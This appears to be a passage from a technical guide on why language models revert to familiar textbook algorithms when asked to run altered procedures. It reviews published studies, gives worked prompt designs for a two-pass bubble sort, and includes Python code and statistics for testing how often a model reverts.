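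The full set has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. GPT-4o-mini altered the mathematics problems, o4-mini filtered out unsuitable versions, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the rest. This left 84 of the 1,100 altered versions.

Jang and colleagues identify three ways in which models depart from the prompt:

- *Interpretation overload.* The model considers many readings of a simple condition and drifts between them.
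- *Input distrust.* The model assumes that the prompt contains a typing error, a bad translation or some other mistake, and dismisses the condition.
- *Partial instruction attention.* The model follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

They compared models that answer with little working to reasoning versions of the same or a related model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without long reasoning and then with it. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

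| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 68 / 37 | 43 / 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 / 38 | 43 / 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 / 53 | 51 / 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 / 66 | 52 / 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30 / 38 | 46 / 42 |

Long reasoning made the Qwen3 models and Claude much worse on the puzzles, made no difference to Gemini, and helped QwQ. The differences on the AIME problems are often within the margin of error because there were only 34 problems. On the original AIME problems, Qwen3-32B with long reasoning got 73% right.

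These results seem to contradict the experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which QwQ and other reasoning models almost never reverted. One likely reason is that they told the models to follow the program even if it was incorrect, which ruled out correcting the author. They also specified the exact procedure in a Python program, so the models didn't have to choose one, as they do when solving a puzzle in prose.

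Jang and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers match the answer to the original problem, so the low scores also can't be read as a reversion rate. They do report a "contamination ratio", the share of paragraphs in a model's working that are closer in meaning to a reference solution for the original problem than to one for the altered problem. Accuracy stayed roughly level up to a ratio of about 40% and then dropped sharply. In runs with wrong answers, the ratio rose as the working went on, as one would expect if models start on the altered problem and gradually shift to the familiar solution.

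Another reason for caution is the quality of the mathematics problems. The paper prints six of the 84 with their solutions, and three of those six are faulty. One asks for every real number x that satisfies this equation:

```
(x^2 + 2x + 1) / (x^2 - 1) = 2
```

The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. In another problem, the letters a to i are assigned the numbers 1 to 9, with a to f consecutive, and the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4) / (7·8·9) is 1/84. The third problem is to find the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

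Six problems are too few to estimate how many of the others are faulty. But a model that treated one of these three as containing a mistake would have been right, and in the first two it would have lost marks for answering correctly. The results on the printed puzzles are more convincing because those puzzles are simpler and have no such errors.

Jang and colleagues also told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. Three versions of this hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%. This was still far below its 73% on the original problems, so treating the alterations as errors probably wasn't its only difficulty.

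Cutting the reasoning short had a stronger effect. When the researchers forced Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens, it got 51% of the altered AIME problems right, but its accuracy on the originals fell to 29%. But long reasoning doesn't lower accuracy in every model. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 27% at low reasoning effort to 39% at high effort on altered problems from another mathematics benchmark.

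### Silent and announced corrections

Correcting the author sometimes helps. If the chess club's procedure accidentally puts the weakest player at the top of the table, the club wants to know. But a programmer who asks what a faulty function prints needs the faulty output, because the corrected output would hide the bug. A teacher with an unusual rule for dropping marks needs the result of that rule, even if it looks odd.

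The text of a procedure often doesn't show which of these cases applies. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 16.5% of people who sent the Padovan loop had meant to write the Fibonacci loop, so out of 1,000 senders, 835 would want 12 and 165 would want 55. A model that silently corrects the loop misleads the 835, while one that silently runs it as written gives the 165 a number they didn't want, and they may not notice their mistake.

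A short note helps both users who intended the variant and users who mistyped the loop. The model can answer 12 and add that the loop would produce Fibonacci numbers and output 55 if the third assignment copied d instead of c. The literal result should come first because the loop in the prompt outputs 12, even if the user mistyped it.

If a script extracts only the final number, it discards any notes the model wrote. In that case, the model should run the procedure as written, and any doubt about it needs a separate field that the script checks.

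If a model writes "this must be a typo" only in its hidden reasoning and then answers 55, the user isn't told that it reverted to the textbook algorithm. *The Illusion of Thinking* concentrated on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models because researchers could read their reasoning, unlike that of OpenAI's o-series.

### What the written working reveals

Users can sometimes see the reversion in the model's written working, as with the 3 at i = 4 in the Padovan example. In the rabbit puzzle, the working includes the sentence where the model changes "permanently" to "temporarily". Judging by the opening paragraphs of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B took account of the altered condition in 96% of its runs on the puzzles, but only 37% of its answers were right. So even when a model's working shows that it noticed an unusual condition, the model may not stick to it.

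*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet reason about 427 unaltered Python programs, with 12 inputs for each. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of input. For every wrong answer, the researchers looked for the first statement where the working departed from the real execution, then classified the failure as a whole.

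The table shows their nine categories, with the number of failures on valid inputs across all four models.

| Category | Failures | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | 670 | Arithmetic, counting or number conversion |
| Indexing | 127 | The wrong position or part of a list |
| Misreported output | 116 | Correct working, but a different final answer |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Missing steps and a jump to the result |
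| Unverified facts or faulty logic | 99 | A plausible claim that the model doesn't check |
| Misread input | 97 | A wrong copy or length of the input |
| Control flow | 89 | A wrong decision about a branch or loop |
| Built-in functions | 55 | A wrong idea of what a Python function does |
| Hallucination | 34 | An invented value or error message |

Reversion is not among the categories, but this study could hardly have detected it. The programs were standard solutions to coding problems, so a model that recalled the usual result would normally have been right. Also, the researchers examined the working only when the answer was wrong. If a model skipped half a loop and still gave the correct output, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did with long lists, its run would not appear in the table.

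A reader can find skipped statements in a trace by comparing it with the program. Misreported outputs are easier to miss because the working is correct and only the final answer is wrong. In one case, Gemini reached "aaayyyaba" in its working but gave "aaayyyaab" as its answer.

In a more extreme example from Panda and colleagues, Mistral-7B answered 12 to a short procedure, then went through the steps correctly and got 8. It still repeated 12 as the final result. A language model writes from left to right, so an answer that comes before the working can't depend on it, even though the working may look like a derivation.

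Working written before the answer can influence it, but may still be a poor account of how the model got there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives an example. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones and carry the 1. But it had reached the correct answer differently, with one set of computations estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit. A model could likewise describe a variant's steps correctly and get its answer by another route.

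A full trace can show that an answer is correct even if it doesn't show how the model got it. If every line follows from the one before under the rules in the prompt, and the answer equals the last value, the answer is correct. The cause of a wrong answer is harder to establish. An incorrect sum in the working may have led to 11, or the model may have reached 11 first and written a sum to fit.

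## Writing a prompt so that the variant is run as written

Suppose someone wants a model to run a bubble sort that stops after two passes, and writes this prompt:

```
procedure bubble_sort(list):
    repeat 2 times:
        for each neighbouring pair, from left to right:
            if the left number > the right number, swap them
    output list

Run bubble_sort on 9, 4, 7, 1, 8, 2.
```

The first pass gives 4, 7, 1, 8, 2, 9 and the second gives 4, 1, 7, 2, 8, 9, which is the correct output. A full sort takes four passes on this list, so a model that reverts to it outputs 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 9.

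The prompt is correct, but it could still lead to that wrong answer because the name suggests a sorted list, the 2 could be a mistake, and the model doesn't have to show any working. The table lists eight measures that might help and whether anyone has tested them on variants. The case for the untested ones is inferred from other tasks.

| Measure | Tested on variants? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
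| Use a reasoning model | Yes | Far fewer reversions on altered programs |
| Ask for a line-by-line trace | Yes | Marginal gains on five altered routines |
| Use new symbols instead of redefining familiar ones | Yes | Better final values for most models |
| Give worked examples | Only on unusual arithmetic | Large gains in some number bases |
| Say that the change is deliberate | Only on altered mathematics problems | Small gains |
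| Use names that don't suggest the standard algorithm | No | Inferred |
| Write the steps in prose instead of code | No | Inferred, with mixed results on standard tasks |
| Split the run into short calls | No | Inferred from long procedures |

There seems to be no study of all these measures together, so nobody knows how much they add to one another.

### Choosing the model first

The measure with the best evidence is using a reasoning model, not changing the prompt's wording. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely or never reverted to the textbook version on the altered list functions. In tests on ordinary programs, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning setting also matters. Reasoning makes each run slower and more expensive because the model writes much more text.

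Reasoning models also seem to make better use of a long prompt. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the same short programs with and without written K rules, keeping every symbol's ordinary meaning. Adding the rules lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 50% to 29% when it answered directly, but raised DeepSeek-Qwen-32B's from 84% to 93%. Most of the measures below make the prompt longer, so a weak model could lose more from the added length than it gains from the clarity.

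The wording still matters with reasoning models, because some that Jang and colleagues tested treated a changed condition as a typo.

### Names and symbols

The name bubble_sort conflicts with the procedure, since a bubble sort returns a sorted list and this procedure often doesn't. Renaming it two_passes removes the conflict and still describes the procedure to a human reader. For the same reason, list_after_passes is a better variable name for the result than sorted_list, which suggests the wrong output.

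The benefit of renaming is an inference, because nobody has compared the same variant with and without its usual name. Accuracy also dropped sharply on variants without names, so renaming alone is not enough.

Renaming may also reduce accuracy. GPT-5.2 did worse on ordinary functions when Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables or rearranged the code. If it did worse because it could no longer recall the benchmark's answers, this wouldn't matter for a variant. But if the new names made the code harder to follow, it would do worse on variants too. Short descriptive names are therefore probably better than random strings.

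The evidence on symbols is more direct. Most models that had to calculate final values handled unfamiliar symbols much better than familiar ones with swapped meanings. The chess club should therefore not write "A > B" to mean "A is higher in the table". It could write "A ranks above B" and define that phrase once.

Ordinary words are probably a better choice than the rare letters that Thimmaiah and colleagues used. Replacing ordinary symbols with those letters raised the median length of their short programs from 81 tokens to 142. However, nobody has tested words on the same programs, and the usual meaning of a phrase like "ranks above" has to agree with the definition.

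The two-pass sort doesn't redefine anything, so it can keep its > sign. In variants that change a comparison, the change should be easy to see. La Malfa and colleagues report that their line-by-line prompt helped with the descending bubble sort when the code had < in place of >. The version that used the larger and smaller of two values still scored zero, but its code also overwrote numbers, so that result doesn't show how much the less direct wording mattered.

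### Saying that the change is deliberate

The next addition describes the unusual behaviour and says that it is intended:

```
The procedure ends after pass 2, even if the numbers are still out of
order. This is deliberate. Do not continue or correct it.
```

Without these lines, a model could reasonably conclude that the author forgot the remaining passes. With them, that reading contradicts the prompt.

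There is little evidence that such a statement helps. Yang and colleagues put an instruction of this kind in every prompt, so its effect is unknown, and the older models often reverted to the textbook algorithm anyway. Jang and colleagues tried a hint that the problem contained no typing errors, but it helped Qwen3-32B only a little.

It's also unclear where the statement should go. Jang and colleagues found that models sometimes follow only the last or most prominent part of the instructions, which is a reason to put the statement near the end or next to the unusual line. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reordering or rephrasing instructions can lower scores by up to 61.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions. With effects that large, a position that works for one model may not work for another.

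#### Does naming the standard algorithm invite it?

Adding "This is not an ordinary bubble sort" to the prompt might lead the model to run an ordinary bubble sort, because the sentence puts the words "bubble sort" back after the author has removed them from the procedure's name.

In the study by Jang and colleagues, the model took "not the Tower of Hanoi" for a typo. This looks like an example, but the phrase may have had no effect, because the puzzle was similar enough to the Tower of Hanoi for the model to recognise it without the name.

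There seems to be no experiment that adds such a sentence to a variant and changes nothing else. Under the earlier weighted-sum account, the sentence could help or hurt. Naming the standard algorithm could make it more probable in advance, while saying that the change is deliberate makes a typing mistake less probable. With the invented odds from that account, the name would have to make the standard algorithm more than 100 times as probable to cancel out the effect of saying the change is deliberate. Real models may not combine the two effects this way, especially if they are simply more likely to produce outputs that are common in text about bubble sort.

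A direct test would use three versions of each prompt: one with no remark, one that describes the unusual behaviour, and one that also names the standard algorithm. The difference in reversion rate between the second and third would be the effect of naming the algorithm.

A prompt for the two-pass sort doesn't need to name bubble sort. "Even if the numbers are still out of order" rules out the full sort, and it's more precise than "not an ordinary bubble sort", which doesn't specify the difference. Naming the textbook algorithm is more useful when the variant is long and the change is small. For example, "this is binary search, except that the loop stops one step earlier" identifies the change immediately, and a model would probably recognise binary search anyway.

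### Asking for a line-by-line trace

La Malfa and colleagues call their line-by-line prompt Chain of Simulation. It begins with the code, followed by three numbered instructions for the model: simulate the program one instruction at a time, report the trace at the end of each iteration, and then think step by step and give the output for a particular input.

The purpose is to stop the model from going straight from familiar-looking code to the familiar result. In the Padovan loop, writing down the correct value at i = 4 also makes the Fibonacci continuation less likely.

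The 2024 paper's main text and the 2025 paper both call the improvement from Chain of Simulation marginal. The 2024 abstract nevertheless presents the method as an effective way to reduce memorisation, and a figure caption in that paper states that it almost always improves accuracy on the variants. The 2025 abstract no longer mentions the method. Neither paper separates reversions from other errors, so even the small gain may not mean fewer reversions.

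The baseline prompt already told the model to think step by step, so the marginal gain is only what the extra instructions added and doesn't show that written working is useless. On simple programs without loops, La Malfa and colleagues found that most errors, including more than 95% of GPT-4's, occurred in replies that gave only the final result.

On unaltered programs, the prompt helped GPT-4 when there were no loops but made it worse at nested loops, where it had been getting the right answers by recognising the pattern. A full trace therefore takes away useful shortcuts as well as harmful ones. Llama-3-70B got slightly worse or stayed the same on programs without loops, and improved a little on nested loops.

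The output can also get very long if the prompt asks for the list after "each iteration", which in a bubble sort could mean each comparison or each pass. Two passes through 40 numbers involve 78 comparisons, so writing the whole list after every comparison takes 3,120 numbers, while writing it after each pass takes only 80. But writing it only after each pass leaves 39 comparisons between one list and the next, which a non-reasoning model may not manage. A compromise is to write the two numbers and the decision for each comparison, and the whole list only at the end of each pass.

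A reasoning model usually writes the trace in its reply after its hidden reasoning, so the trace may do little to improve the answer. In that case, its main use is to give the reader something to check.

### Complete traces with wrong steps

A model told to write out every step can produce a complete record that is still wrong. The clearest figures come from *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026), which tested how well openly available models follow instructions in an unusual order. Each prompt contained between 10 and 300 numbered quiz questions, and each question ended with an arrow to the one the model had to answer next. In one condition the arrows led through the questions in order, and in the other they jumped around. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

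| Model | One question per prompt | In order | Jumping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |

The models produced most of the correct answers but put them in the wrong positions. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were answers to a different question. The scoring makes the failures look worse than they were, because when a model skips one question, every later answer is in the wrong position.

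The prompt also made it hard for a non-reasoning model to keep track of which question it had reached. It began "You are a program executor, not a commentator" and allowed no output except the list of answers, so the model couldn't write down its place. The results show at least that telling a model to act like a program isn't enough to make it do so.

In the Emory University thesis *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) tried to fix the problem with better prompts. Reicin compared the original prompt with one in which the model planned first, one that supplied the whole path through the questions, and one in which the model wrote out the path itself. The structured prompts raised coverage, which measures whether models attempt all the required steps, from about 21% to about 90%, but raised accuracy only from about 2% to about 22%.

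These tasks are not variants of known algorithms, but the gap between a complete trace and a correct one matters to anyone who judges a run by its trace. A model can write a line for every step and still carry out the wrong steps. In the two-pass sort, a trace that looks thorough can even be a bad sign, because a model that has reverted to the full sort will write more passes than the procedure has.

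Reicin also found that models did about 17% better with paths they had written themselves than with supplied paths in the same format. This suggests asking a model to list the passes and the stopping point before it starts, though nobody has tested this on variants. The model could still plan the standard algorithm instead of the variant, but the error would be visible early, for example if the plan included "repeat until the list is in order".

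### Prose or code

The strongest result in favour of prose over code is for standard algorithms. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested 26 algorithms from a well-known textbook on ten random inputs each. They prompted the models with each algorithm both as Python code and as numbered steps in English, which used instructions such as "go back to Step 1" instead of loops. GPT-4 solved all 260 cases with the English steps and 65.4% with the code. The two older models improved much less with the English steps, from 27.3% to 35.0% and from 25.4% to 36.2%.

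The English steps did more than translate the code, however:

- They contained actual values, such as "i < 4" instead of "i < n".
- They gave the position of every element in a list that didn't change.
- For some comparisons, the model first had to subtract one value from the other and then look at the sign.
- The prompt already included the first line of the working, so that the model would continue the run and not just describe the procedure.

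The experiment therefore compares detailed instructions with bare code, and can't show whether English itself helped.

Some of the difference also came from how the models reported their answers. With code, text-davinci-003 never gave the right final answer for bubble sort, but in six of the ten runs every intermediate list was correct. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved all ten bubble sort cases with code, compared with six with the English steps.

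Later work doesn't consistently favour words or code. In 2025, La Malfa and colleagues described the same series of trades once in words and once as lines of code. GPT-4 did better with the words and GPT-4o with the code. *LogicIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions generated from code functions, reports that most popular models followed fewer than 60% of the instructions correctly, and that thinking before answering helped. That score doesn't show whether the models would have done better with the code itself.

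Describing a variant in prose may also make the model less likely to produce a memorised result, because code for standard algorithms appears all over the internet, whereas a particular set of English steps does not. Zheng and colleagues make the related argument that if GPT-4 had memorised its answers, it should have done just as well with the familiar code. But nobody seems to have tested the same variant in both formats, and prose can be ambiguous where code is not. For example, "Go through the list twice" leaves unclear whether to compare neighbours or look for the smallest number.

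Details such as filled-in values and a fixed place for the answer work in either format. Their prompts include "Do not jump steps. Do not stop before completion." In a variant sort that stops early, a model might take "completion" to mean a sorted list, so the prompt should state exactly when the procedure is complete.

### Worked examples

An example should show something that the textbook version would not produce. For the Padovan loop, any trace that goes as far as i = 4 is enough, because the values differ from there on. The two-pass sort is more awkward, since its two passes are the same as the first two passes of a full sort. Only the stopping point differs. The example therefore has to end with a list that is still out of order:

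```
Example for 6, 5, 3, 0:
pass 1: 6 5 swap, 6 3 swap, 6 0 swap -> 5, 3, 0, 6
pass 2: 5 3 swap, 5 0 swap, 5 6 keep -> 3, 0, 5, 6
answer: 3, 0, 5, 6
```

The closest evidence on worked examples comes from arithmetic in unusual number bases. They helped GPT-4 a great deal, but Gemma-2 9B still got most sums wrong when the correction depended on the digits. A single example helps even less. Every main test in PLSemanticsBench included one, and most models still did badly on the swapped operators.

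La Malfa and colleagues tested two additions to prompts for ordinary code separately: one to three example programs with traces, and an explanation of each operation. Neither helped, and the example programs made Llama-3-70B worse on long programs because they used up space in its context. They suggest that the models had already learned the operations and the format, so the examples added no information. That explanation would not apply to a variant, where the example shows an unfamiliar rule.

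Examples can contain mistakes, so it's worth producing them with an interpreter where possible. The trace in the example printed in their paper starts with a4 equal to 4, although the program never gives a4 a value. Models also sometimes copy an answer from the prompt, as Olmo-3-7B may have done with 42. The example above shares no numbers with the real input, so a copied answer would be easy to spot.

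### The full prompt

This is the two-pass sort with all the additions that apply to it:

```
procedure two_passes(list):
    make one pass through the list        (pass 1)
    make one pass through the list        (pass 2)
    output the list as it stands

one pass:
    for each neighbouring pair, from left to right:
        if the left number > the right number, swap them

The procedure ends after pass 2, even if the numbers are still out of
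order. This is deliberate. Do not continue or correct it.

Write one line for each pass. List every comparison in order, with
"swap" or "keep", followed by the whole list. Write the answer last.

Example for 6, 5, 3, 0:
pass 1: 6 5 swap, 6 3 swap, 6 0 swap -> 5, 3, 0, 6
pass 2: 5 3 swap, 5 0 swap, 5 6 keep -> 3, 0, 5, 6
answer: 3, 0, 5, 6

Run two_passes on 9, 4, 7, 1, 8, 2.
If you think the procedure contains a mistake, say so on a separate
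line after the answer.
```

Each addition excludes a particular way of misreading or avoiding the task, provided that the model follows it:

| Stage | Addition | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The name two_passes | Taking the name as a request for a sorted list |
| 2 | Two written passes instead of "repeat 2 times" | Overlooking the 2 or treating it as a typo |
| 3 | The statement that stopping early is deliberate | Adding the passes that the author seems to have forgotten |
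| 4 | One line per pass, with the answer last | Giving the sorted list without doing the comparisons |
| 5 | The example | Reading "pass" as a single swap, or as sorting until the list is in order |
| 6 | A separate line for doubts | Changing the answer as the only way to point out a mistake |

Stage 2 writes out each pass separately instead of using a loop, so the text differs from the textbook version in more than one place. A single changed number could be a typo, but someone is unlikely to write out two separate passes by accident. This works only for short procedures, since a variant with 30 passes would need a loop again.

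A correct reply contains these lines:

```
pass 1: 9 4 swap, 9 7 swap, 9 1 swap, 9 8 swap, 9 2 swap -> 4, 7, 1, 8, 2, 9
pass 2: 4 7 keep, 7 1 swap, 7 8 keep, 8 2 swap, 8 9 keep -> 4, 1, 7, 2, 8, 9
answer: 4, 1, 7, 2, 8, 9
```

If the model continues sorting, a third line appears, and after one extra pass the list is 1, 4, 2, 7, 8, 9. If it jumps to the sorted list, the answer doesn't match the list after pass 2. The format makes these two failures easy to see, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the procedure.

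The prompt is now several times as long as the original. Stages 1 to 3 add only a few lines and may well be enough for a capable reasoning model. The trace and the example are more useful with weaker models, or when someone needs to check the working.

### Splitting the run into short calls

The last measure is to give the model only part of the procedure at a time. For a variant that stops after two passes, software sends the model the list with instructions for one pass, sends the returned list back with the same instructions, and then stops. The model doesn't have to count passes, and neither prompt mentions the early stop, so the model can't "correct" it by following the textbook version.

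A model can still revert to the textbook algorithm within a single call. "Compare neighbours and swap them if they are in the wrong order" looks like part of a bubble sort, so a model might return the fully sorted list after the first call. The instructions therefore need to state that a single pass may leave the list out of order.

No study has directly tested whether splitting a run into shorter ones helps with variants, but shorter runs are generally more reliable, as Panda and colleagues found with chains of arithmetic. Jaffe and colleagues found that nearly all correct answers in the jumping condition of the quiz experiment came within about the first 20 questions.

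IRSA, an older method that Jojic and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a partial form of splitting. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, IRSA uses example traces to get the model to run an algorithm, then deletes the working after each iteration and keeps only the current state. When the task was to find the longest common subsequence of two short sequences, IRSA reached 93% with a model from the GPT-3 family. A related model, text-davinci-003, reached 71% with the English steps of Zheng and colleagues, while GPT-4 reached 100% without any deletion. These scores don't show how much the deletion contributed, because IRSA also used examples and the models differed.

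Errors still accumulate when the task is split into separate calls. If each of the 78 comparisons on a list of 40 gets its own call, and each call is 99% accurate, only about 46% of runs are free of mistakes. Splitting helps only if the model makes fewer mistakes per step in a short call than in a long one. It can also cause errors, because a call may lack information that was in another part of the prompt. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding that breaking prompts into parts can make models worse at following complex instructions.

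The software also takes work to write, and a program that can count passes can compare numbers too, so it would make no sense to use a model for the comparisons in the list 9, 4, 7, 1, 8, 2. A model would be useful if the list contained customer complaints to be ordered by how serious they were. The model would judge two complaints at a time, and the software would do the swapping and stop after the second pass.

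## Testing for reversion and handing the run to an interpreter

Even a carefully written prompt for the two-pass sort doesn't tell its author how often a given model will follow it. A small test can estimate that:

1. Write both the variant and the textbook version as ordinary code.
2. Generate inputs and keep only the distinguishing ones, on which the two programs give different outputs.
3. Run the prompt on each of these inputs, with the model and settings intended for real use.
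4. Sort the answers into three groups: those that match the variant, those that match the textbook version, and all others.

In Python, the variant and the sorting of answers look like this:

```
def two_passes(numbers):                # the variant
    result = list(numbers)
    for p in range(2):
        for j in range(len(result) - 1):
            if result[j] > result[j + 1]:
                result[j], result[j + 1] = result[j + 1], result[j]
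    return result

def classify(numbers, answer):
    if answer == two_passes(numbers):
        return "variant"
    if answer == sorted(numbers):       # the textbook version
        return "textbook"
    return "other"
```

Python's built-in `sorted` gives the same list as a full bubble sort. The share of answers in the "textbook" group is the reversion rate, which Yang and colleagues calculated for many programs and this test calculates for one. The full replies are worth keeping because those in the "textbook" group show whether the model announced the change.

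If no inputs are left after step 2, the two programs probably do the same thing. The person or model that coded the variant may have written the textbook version by mistake.

### Choosing the inputs

The list 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 is a poor test of a two-pass limit. Although the list is thoroughly jumbled, two passes happen to sort it completely, so a model that ignores the limit and runs a full sort still gives the right answer.

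| Input | After two passes | Fully sorted | Distinguishing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | no |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |

The second list looks almost sorted, but it still reveals a full sort because the 1 has to move four places and two passes can move it only two. Two passes completely sort 54 of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers, so a model that reverted to a full sort every time would still get about 45% of the answers right on random lists of this length.

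Other variants need other test inputs. A test of the chess club's tie-break by joining date needs a league table in which at least two players have equal points.

With yes-or-no outputs, a slip looks like a reversion even on distinguishing inputs, and a model that guessed at random would appear to revert half the time. Asking for a more informative output fixes this. In the variant that tests whether n + 1 is prime, the prompt could ask for the smallest divisor above 1 of the number tested. For n = 8, the variant tests 9 and gives 3, while the textbook version tests 8 and gives 2, so a reply of 5 would be recognisable as a slip. This also makes n = 8 a distinguishing input, since both versions answer "no" when the output is yes or no.

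### Checking intermediate values

A partial reversion, such as the single misreading that ends the Padovan loop at 14, goes into the "other" group with the arithmetic slips. To tell the two apart, the tester can compare the model's trace with an interpreter's record, find the first value that differs, and run the textbook line from the model's previous row. At i = 6, for example, the Padovan loop sets b to 3, and the Fibonacci line would set it to 4. A 4 in the trace suggests that the model read the line as the Fibonacci one, while a 5 suggests some other slip.

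Intermediate values can also show that a model ran the procedure incorrectly but still got the correct answer. If the trace for 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 contains a third pass, the model did not stop where the procedure stops, even though its final list is right. Training on final answers alone can reward such faulty reasoning, so *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a method for training models to predict what code does, inserts checkpoints into a program and compares the model's prediction at each one with the interpreter's value.

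Another check is to ask the model for an input that produces a given result. Hasanov, Hassan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that predicting outputs for given inputs is too narrow a test of whether a model understands a program. Their benchmark also asks how an input must change to produce a particular behaviour. For the two-pass sort, the tester could ask for a list that the procedure leaves out of order, then run the procedure on the model's list in an interpreter. A model that takes the procedure for a full sort should have trouble finding such a list, since a full sort never leaves a list out of order. Nobody seems to have tried this as a test for reversion.

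### How many runs are enough

If a model reverts with probability r on each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one reversion in n runs is:

```
1 - (1 - r)^n
```

| Reversion rate | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues measured the 16% and 3% rates for GPT-4o and QwQ-32B on altered list functions. These are averages over many programs, so the rate for any one variant could be much higher or lower, but they still help in choosing how many runs to do. At these rates, 20 runs would very probably detect reversion in a model like GPT-4o but would miss it in a model like QwQ more than half the time.

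A test without any reversions doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n:

- 20 clean runs: at most about 15%
- 100 clean runs: at most about 3%
- 300 clean runs: at most about 1%

(For 20 runs the exact bound is 13.9%. The approximation improves as n grows.)

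The acceptable reversion rate depends on the use. A club that prints one league table a season can check it by hand, but a script that runs a procedure 10,000 times would return about 100 textbook results at a rate of 1%.

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on the same input can be far from independent. Suppose a model always reverts on 16% of lists and never on the rest. Twenty runs on one randomly chosen list have a 16% chance of exposing the problem, while one run on each of twenty randomly chosen lists has a 97% chance. Testing many different inputs is therefore better than repeating a few.

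The test inputs must also be as long as the real ones, because skipped steps and execution errors both depend on length. If the league has 40 players, the test tables should have 40 rows.

The result applies only to the model and settings in the test. A new model version, a lower reasoning setting, or an edit to the prompt can change the reversion rate. Anyone who saves the inputs and the two programs can easily repeat the test after each change.

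### What an interpreter fixes

If a procedure is pure calculation, running it as real code prevents arithmetic slips, skipped steps and misread lines during the run. It also avoids the difficulty with redefined symbols, as long as the code defines them correctly.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured how much difference the interpreter makes. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks and compared three methods:

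| Method | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| The model writes a Python program and simulates it | 17.4% |
| Python runs the same program | 48.8% |

Writing code barely helped the model unless Python ran the code. In 33.1% of cases, running the program in the interpreter produced the right answer when the model's own simulation of it did not. The reverse happened in 1.6% of cases.

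The absolute scores are probably too low. On a group of five tasks that includes sorting and scheduling, even the programs run in Python scored 0%. These models can surely write a sorting function, so they may not have followed the answer format.

The six models were also fairly weak, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a smaller set of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 got 41% right by simulating its code and 54% with Python, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73% and 78%. But the percentages cover different numbers of replies, and for Opus only 158 simulated answers and 138 from Python. If all the missing answers counted as wrong, Opus would do slightly better by simulating, at 33% to 31%, while GPT-5.4 would still do better with Python. The advantage of an interpreter on ordinary tasks may therefore be small for the strongest models. None of these tasks was a deliberate variant, so the results don't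 measure the benefit of avoiding reversions.

Using a tool for a single step helps less than running the whole program. Abdollahi and colleagues report that tools corrected 58% of computation errors, but the models didn't call the tools themselves. The researchers took 439 wrong answers that contained a miscalculation, wrote each failed calculation in Python by hand, and ran it. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its working, and had it finish the task again. After this, 181 answers were still wrong.

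The 58% therefore depends on people who already knew which step had failed. The researchers also didn't compare it with the result of asking the model to try again, which might have corrected some answers too. In the remaining cases, some models didn't use the supplied result properly, while others mishandled a loop or branch or made new mistakes. Running the entire program would have avoided all 439 errors, since that is how the researchers obtained the correct outputs.

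### When the model writes the code

Someone has to translate the pseudocode into real code before an interpreter can run it. If a model does the translation, it can restore the textbook version, and the interpreter will then run the wrong procedure exactly as written. Tong and colleagues found that about 70% of the failures among their executed programs were wrong answers rather than crashes or timeouts.

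An early example comes from *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022), which tested OpenAI's Codex model on problems from a programming website. When the researchers changed one problem from finding the sum of the elements in a set to finding their product, Codex still wrote the program for the sum. It failed on 17 of 20 altered problems, often by returning the original solution.

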